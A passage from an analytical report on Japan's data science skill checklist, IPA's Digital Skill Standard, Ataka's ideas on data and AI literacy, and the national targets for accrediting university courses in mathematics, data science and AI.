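| Fusion | 125 | 0, 47, 78 | 14 | Breaking complex work into units an AI agent can handle |
| Data science | 354 | 108, 157, 89 | 77 | Turning a problem into a hypothesis that data can test |
| Data engineering | 180 | 58, 81, 41 | 32 | Building a system that lets a language model look up company documents |
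| Value creation | 153 | 51, 51, 51 | 43 | Running a small trial with a clear purpose |

The foundation group collects basics that the committee had previously spread across the three skill sets, such as data ethics, logical thinking and simple use of generative AI. It is the most useful part for people who won't become data scientists, and its one-star items cover nearly all the data content in IPA's literacy standard for all working people. The committee also shows where the two levels of the national model curriculum for universities fit on its ladder.

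Fusion items need all three of business, science and engineering skills. They cover AI agents, robots, connected devices, systems that combine text with images or sound, and the governance of data and AI. One item is deciding where a person must step in before an agent makes an important decision. None is a one-star item, so beginners have to start elsewhere. Some are very specialised. A three-star item on robots involves storing and managing more than 100 terabytes of data a month, which few companies will ever have.

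In data science, the committee gave more weight to hypothesis testing and causal inference (working out whether one thing causes another), and added skills for testing language models and generating video. In data engineering, it updated four areas: data platforms spread across an organisation, cloud automation, security and privacy, and generative AI. For generative AI, it shifted the emphasis from using the technology to building it into larger systems.

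The value creation group has 51 topics, each with exactly one item per star. No other group is nearly as regular, and real skills rarely divide so evenly. The committee seems to have drawn a grid and filled in the boxes, including some for which it had little to say.

The committee kept the rule on compulsory items when it presented version 6, but announced no new pass marks. The finished checklist was on the Society's website by April 2026, when IPA linked to it. The committee planned to update its guide around March 2026 and the examination around November.

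### How IPA uses the list

IPA's Digital Skill Standard is a guide for companies that want to change their business with data and digital technology. It has a literacy part for all workers and a specialist part covering six types of worker, including data scientists. In the April 2026 revision, IPA used the Society's five groups as its reference for the data scientist's roles and drew its suggested study topics mainly from the two-star items of version 6.

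IPA did not adopt the ladder. In the specialist part, it sets no detailed grades and assumes a person who can work alone and train juniors. It also splits the job in two. A *data business strategist* needs high practical skill in planning and governing the use of data and AI, but only has to be able to explain machine learning. A *data science professional* needs strong statistics and machine learning skills and a working knowledge of strategy. Data engineers belong to a new, separate type called data management.

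This is a more realistic picture of how companies hire than the Society's definition, in which one professional combines all the skill sets. The committee partly conceded this in 2015 when it said that senior people would work in teams. IPA also warns that collecting skills at random won't transform a company that hasn't decided what it wants to do, and the same applies to the Society's list.

### Where the list is weak

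The most obvious objection to the list is its length. Version 6 has 845 skills, and going through them at one a minute would take 14 hours. The committee can reply that nobody needs all of them, and that the 33 foundation items are a manageable place to start. But the committee, like most groups that write standards, finds it easier to add skills than to drop them. The number of one-star data science items, which are for apprentices, has doubled since 2015, from 54 to 108.

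Vagueness is a more serious fault, because it defeats the purpose of the list. One compulsory three-star item in value creation is the ability to form "new meaning structures" (新しい意味構造) across organisations, cultures and fields. The accompanying explanation clarifies this a little, describing someone who notices when groups use the same words differently and brings them to a common understanding. That is a real skill, useful when engineers and salespeople disagree about what counts as a "customer", for example. But two interviewers could easily disagree about whether an applicant has it, which would recreate the 2013 mismatch between employers and applicants. The problem predates version 6, as the committee included an item in 2023 about feeling an intuitive thrill at new AI services and looking into the technology behind them.

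A company could test other items in the same group. For example, an associate should be able to design how people and AI share a job, including what happens when the AI fails. An interviewer can give an applicant a real process and ask for such a design. The committee could rewrite the vaguer, more grandly worded items in this way without losing much substance.

It is harder to say whether such a list can identify unconventional people, the *ijin* Ataka hopes for. The grading makes some allowance for them. Someone brilliant at data science can reach the full level in that area without any business skills, and while missing half of the three-star items. A few items also reward originality. In the 2021 version, for example, one three-star business skill is coining a word for an unnamed pattern in the data.

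In the same version, however, the compulsory items required even an assistant in business to keep to the schedule and finish what the team leader asked for. Most employers would insist on that, but it would exclude some of the misfits Ataka wants schools to protect. The committee has never written a checklist for the senior level, where people go beyond existing methods. It could hardly do so, since nobody can list a skill that doesn't exist yet. An employer who hires strictly by the list will find competent colleagues for an *ijin*, but will need another way to identify the *ijin*.

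## Data and AI literacy for everyone, and Japan's national targets

The Society wrote its checklist for people who work with data for a living. For everybody else Ataka has a much shorter list, the four things he thinks an educated person needs. He calls them the modern liberal arts, and in his decks he spells out what each one involves:

- *Mother tongue*: stating a thought clearly, arguing for it, and understanding correctly what other people write and say.
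- *World language*: the same in English (or Chinese, in the 2023 version), plus finding information quickly and making a point precisely but with respect.
- *Problem solving*: framing the problem, dividing it into parts that neither overlap nor leave gaps, asking "so what?" until the findings mean something, and then getting a result.
- *Data and AI literacy*: reasoning from data, and enough mathematics and computing to do it.

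The fourth part has grown since 2018, when Ataka called it "data literacy" and listed analysis, statistics and the basics of information science and data engineering. By March 2023 he had added AI to the name, and linear algebra, calculus and prompt engineering (the skill of writing instructions for an AI model) to the list. In data engineering, he only wants people to lose their fear of tools that handle more data than anyone could by hand, starting with Excel and moving on, if possible, to the database language SQL and the programming language Python.

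Prompting has become outdated fastest, because models now follow plain instructions well and much of the skill is now just saying clearly what one wants, which was already in the first part. Teaching everyone calculus and linear algebra is harder to justify. People who build models need them, but someone deciding whether to trust a forecast mostly needs statistics.

Ataka's best argument for more mathematics is that people think linearly. He compares two quantities that both start at 1, the first growing by 1 a day and the second by 10 per cent a day. On day 30 the first is ahead, at 30 against 15.9. By day 60 the second is ahead, at 277 against 60, and by day 90 it has reached 4,830 against 90. Anyone who watched only the first month would wrongly expect the first to stay ahead. This is a good reason to teach exponential growth, which pupils can learn without calculus.

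He also told the curriculum panel that the median high-school pupil does arithmetic at the level of the fourth year of primary school. He again cites his own talk as the source, and the claim seems hard to reconcile with Japan's high TIMSS scores, which he shows in the same slides. If he is right, many pupils need to learn fractions well before they study matrices.

### Why users of AI need to know more

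Ataka thinks capable machines increase what people have to learn. He made this case to the Society's committee in March 2023, a week after the release of GPT-4. Companies used to look for "T-shaped" people, with one deep specialism and some knowledge of other fields. He argued that people suddenly had to cope with much greater breadth.

Ataka lists understanding what an AI model produces and finding fault with it among the basic skills, because one person may now have to judge work that spans several fields. If a city official asks a model for a flood plan, for example, the official has to accept or reject all of the hydrology, law and budgeting in the answer. Previously, three departments would have written those parts and been responsible for them. Ataka thinks judging a model's output takes wide learning and a set of values.

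The argument works better for mistakes a broadly educated official will notice, such as the plan putting the shelter on low ground, than for those that take a hydrologist to catch, such as a wrong drainage coefficient. As models improve, more of the remaining mistakes require a specialist. Breadth helps people see whether an answer serves its purpose and whom to ask about it, but it won't let them check everything themselves.

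### A worked example: Covid in Tokyo

To show what the literacy is for, Ataka uses a sum that a primary-school pupil could do. In the summer of 2022, new infections in Tokyo peaked at up to about seven times their level of the previous summer, when the Delta variant had frightened everyone. New severe cases peaked at about a quarter of the earlier level. The severity rate is severe cases divided by infections, so the 2022 rate as a fraction of the 2021 rate was:

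(1/4) ÷ 7 = 1/28

Ataka rounds this to 1/30. The figure is a ratio of two rates, not the chance of becoming severely ill. If one in 100 infected people had become severely ill in 2021 (an invented figure), the rate in 2022 would have been one in 2,800.

He calculates the actual rate from late November 2022, when Tokyo averaged 2.1 new severe cases and 11,047 new infections a day, or about one severe case per 5,260 infections. He compares this with one in 700 for seasonal flu. He concludes that the Japanese did not wear masks enough when they were unvaccinated and in danger, and could not take them off once the danger had passed. He sees this as *kūki* outweighing facts.

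The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't explain why the rate fell. If Tokyo's clinics found more of the mild infections in 2022 than in 2021, the rate would drop even if the disease were just as dangerous. Unreported home tests would push the rate up instead. The rate also drops when the people infected are younger. Most importantly, far more people had been vaccinated by 2022, and the virus had changed. An unvaccinated 80-year-old man could not conclude that his own risk had fallen to one twenty-eighth of what it was.

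Ataka's flu comparison breaks his own rule about comparing like with like. His flu figure counts people who died or became severely ill, while his Covid figure counts only severe cases. He warns that the denominators differ, because one is patients who saw a doctor and the other is reported infections, but he doesn't mention that the numerators differ too. This matters because Tokyo defined severe cases by the use of machines such as ventilators, so an old person who died without one might never be counted. A low rate can also still mean many deaths when there are many infections, and nationally, more people died of Covid in the summer of 2022 than in the summer of 2021.

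### What "AI-ready" means

Ataka described a whole society with these skills in June 2018, for a government council that was drafting principles for human-centred AI. Ataka (2018), in *“AI ready”とは何か？*, labels it a tentative sketch and sets the present beside the state he wants:

| | Japan in 2018 | An AI-ready society |
|---|---|---|
| People | A small minority understand mathematics and data | Everyone with higher education can use both; teenagers can do simple tuning and training of models |
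| Companies | Can't renew a business with AI without outside vendors | Most employ an "architect" who can |
| Data | A month to extract, half a year to combine, a year to clean | Available almost at once and ready to join up |
| Citizens | Low literacy and disputes over privacy block the use of data | People give data and benefit in return |
| Older managers | Defend rules and vested interests | Lend the young their credit, contacts and capital |

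Ataka wanted engineers who apply AI to be as common as the electrical shop on the corner. He also proposed treating the basic education that AI requires as a human right.

The sketch is useful because it shows that literacy is only one of several conditions. A well-taught employee still can't do much with data that takes a year to clean. But Ataka gives no thresholds, so nobody could say when Japan had become AI-ready. He also treats resistance over privacy largely as a failure of education, but some people will refuse to share their data because they understand exactly what a company plans to do with it.

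### From a pyramid to national targets

Official planning began with specialists. In 2015 an expert panel from universities and industry proposed training data scientists at six levels. At the bottom, 500,000 students a year would become literate. Above them came 50,000 apprentices, 5,000 people able to work alone, 500 "master carpenters", 50 who could represent the industry, and 5 world leaders. The exact tenfold steps show that the panel was illustrating a pyramid and had not based the figures on a count of jobs. The four middle levels are the same as the Society's. The panel thought the worst shortage was of master carpenters, and wanted a national centre to train 500 a year, whose skills would then spread to the levels below.

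Some of the panel's wording is very close to Ataka's. It asked for people passionate about solving real problems, and for data-driven thinking on top of the mother tongue, a world language and IT. Ataka gave his talk in May 2015, and the panel's text cites company rankings from that July, so it was finished after his talk. His ideas were therefore circulating among officials early on, though others held them too.

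*ＡＩ戦略 2019* (2019), the official text of AI Strategy 2019, contains the targets Japan adopted. 統合イノベーション戦略推進会議, a government council on innovation strategy, agreed on the strategy in June 2019 and set the goals with 2025 in mind.

| Who | What they should gain | People a year |
|---|---|---|
| High-school leavers | The mathematics, science and computing that data science and AI rest on | About 1,000,000 (all) |
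| University and technical-college students | Beginner-level mathematics, data science and AI | About 500,000 (all) |
| Some of the same students | Applied basics: using these in their own field | About 250,000 |
| Working adults | Basic knowledge and practical skills | About 1,000,000 |
| Experts | The ability to innovate and compete worldwide | About 2,000, including 100 of the top class |

The council also gave the figure of a million adults a year for people who can solve local problems with AI, but did not say whether these are the same people as the first million.

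Its footnotes explain where the numbers came from. The target for adults started with a quarter of a workforce of 60 million, or 15 million people, subtracted five million new graduates and spread the rest over ten years. The target for applied basics combined all 160,000 students a year in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine with about 30 per cent of the 370,000 in the humanities and social sciences. The target for experts was based on the roughly 6,000 Japanese companies with capital of at least ¥1 billion, and the target for the top class on the country's 500 or so industries. These are rules of thumb, and nobody had measured how many such people the economy could employ.

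### How a university course gets accredited

To reach the student targets, a consortium of universities wrote a model curriculum and the government began accrediting courses that follow it. *2025年度 数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定校公表* (2025), a report by 旺文社 教育情報センター, an educational publisher's research centre, describes the two levels, literacy and applied basics. At the literacy level, students learn how data affects society, how to read and handle data, and which ethical and legal points to watch. At the applied basics level, they learn to draw meaning from data, feed it back into practical work and use AI on problems in their own subject.

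Neither level makes anyone a data scientist. In the 2015 pyramid, literacy is one step below the Society's apprentice level. The Society's entry-level examination covers both its one-star skills and the literacy curriculum. But version 6 has 238 one-star items, far more than a short introductory course could teach.

A university applies for accreditation with a regular course that earns credit. According to Kashima (2022), in *数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定制度（MDASH）による新たな価値創出*, the course has to cover everything in the relevant model curriculum, and students have to complete all of it. A review committee examines the application and the education minister grants accreditation. Distinctive literacy courses could also earn a "Plus" award if the university had arrangements to enrol at least half of all its students. In 2021, 11 of the 78 accredited courses earned it. MEXT stopped making new Plus awards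 at the literacy level in 2026.

Accreditation is not hard to obtain. 旺文社 教育情報センター's *2022年度 数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定校公表* (2022) reports that every course that applied that year was accredited. Universities also had a financial reason to apply, because the council planned to direct subsidies to those that added teaching in mathematics, data science and AI.

Ataka lists himself as vice-chair of the panel that designed the scheme. A separate committee judges the applications, and MEXT did not include him among its six members in 2026. A vice-chair has a say in the design, but we can't tell from the title which parts of the scheme were his or whether it would have been different without him.

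### Did Japan meet the targets?

In August 2025 MEXT counted 592 literacy courses with room for about 550,000 students in each year group, above the target of 500,000. The 366 applied courses had room for about 250,000, in line with the target. A year later MEXT reported 655 literacy courses with about 610,000 places and 421 applied courses with about 290,000.

Japan met both student targets if each available place counts as a student. But the council wanted every student to *acquire* the basics, and a university can offer every student a place without most of them taking it. The literacy places now exceed the council's estimate of all graduates, so the figure clearly measures capacity.

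The courses also vary widely in how many credits they require. A Japanese bachelor's degree takes at least 124 credits, and 30 of the 46 literacy courses newly accredited in 2026 require only one or two. That year's applied courses all count towards the same target, but their requirements range from 2 credits at the International University of Health and Welfare to 32 in information sciences at Hiroshima City University.

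There is little evidence about what students learn. Josai International University reviewed its own courses and found that 84.1 per cent of students in its applied classes thought the explanations clear and easy to follow. Their grades did not match these ratings, and the university concluded that there was a gap between understanding a class and mastering the skill. This result may not hold at other universities, but it suggests that student surveys are not a reliable way to judge the courses.

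In its August 2026 announcement, MEXT still used the 2025 targets as its benchmark and set no later ones. The bigger change may come in schools. In September 2025 the ministry's curriculum advisers proposed a separate lower-secondary subject for information and technology, which is close to Ataka's plan for technology and home economics. The new subject would reach children who never go to university, though not before about 2030.

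### Where Ataka and the targets differ

Ataka and the council agree that students of every subject should learn data and AI literacy. Both compare it to reading, writing and the abacus, the old basics of Japanese schooling.

They differ more over timing. Ataka told the curriculum panel that university is too late to teach the risks of data and AI, such as misleading charts, biased models and faked images, and that the half of young people who don't go to university should know about them too. The council did include all high-school leavers, and the computing course Information I became compulsory in 2022. But the model curriculum and the accreditation scheme are for higher education. Yasumoto, Haraguchi and colleagues, at Hyogo Prefecture's teacher-training institute, noted in *数理・データサイエンス・AI教育における小・中・高等学校の体系的な取組の提案* that schools had no systematic counterpart, and began to map school lessons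 onto the university courses. The accreditation scheme also encourages links with schools. MEXT divides the country into nine regions, each with a lead university whose tasks include working with high schools.

Ataka's proposal to make linear algebra, calculus and statistics compulsory goes further than the council's plans. The council wanted every pupil to learn the basic methods of data analysis, but it planned its material on probability, statistics and linear algebra mainly for those going on to higher education.

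The gap is widest for leaders. A ministry can count 2,000 experts a year by deciding which degrees or programmes qualify, but this doesn't work for *ijin*, because Ataka defines them by what they do with their ability, often years after any course. He would probably not want a target for such unusual people anyway, because it would give universities a reason to apply the label to their best examinees.

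### Does Japan need more trained people, or better managers?

IPA found in 2025 that 85.1 per cent of Japanese firms lacked the staff they needed for digital transformation. This figure fits Ataka's old complaint, but it is weak evidence that the targets failed. The first accredited courses date from 2021, so few of their students had started work by then. Firms also judged their own shortages, and a firm with bigger plans will report a bigger shortage.

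The shortage may also be one that student courses can't fix. Kenji Kushida (2020), a researcher at Stanford, argues in *「AI人材」育成の真価は課題設定能力* that the AI talent Japan most needs is managers who can put AI to use. He warns that the training drive could waste a lot of money unless its planners first ask how AI creates value and how the best companies and universities find or train their people. He thinks government and companies should focus on the ability to frame problems.

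Ataka agrees with most of this. From the start, he counted managers among the groups that fell short, and in 2018 he complained that companies had nobody to connect a business problem with the science and engineering. Framing problems is also one of the four parts of his basic education. But he would not give up mass literacy to get better managers. Kushida's point is strongest for the near future, since a student who takes a literacy course at 19 may not run a department until 45. The target of a million working adults a year matters more for today's managers, and the accreditation figures don't cover it.

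Humanities students are the hardest to reach. Azusa Kashima (2023), in *デジタル人材育成加速の背景*, interviewed Tetsuo Goda, a senior official who had worked on science policy at the Cabinet Office. Goda worried, as Ataka does, that the humanities track cuts pupils off from science for life, but he blamed a society in which people can get by without it. He did not want to turn everyone into a scientist, because people trained to look at society often notice the problems worth solving.

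By the council's own calculation, the applied target left out about 70 per cent of humanities and social science students. For them, the national programme may amount to a single two-credit course. The council also wanted many more universities to include Information I in their entrance examinations, regardless of faculty, and the subject was added to the national entrance test in January 2025. That may make humanities applicants study computing, but it doesn't stop them from dropping mathematics.
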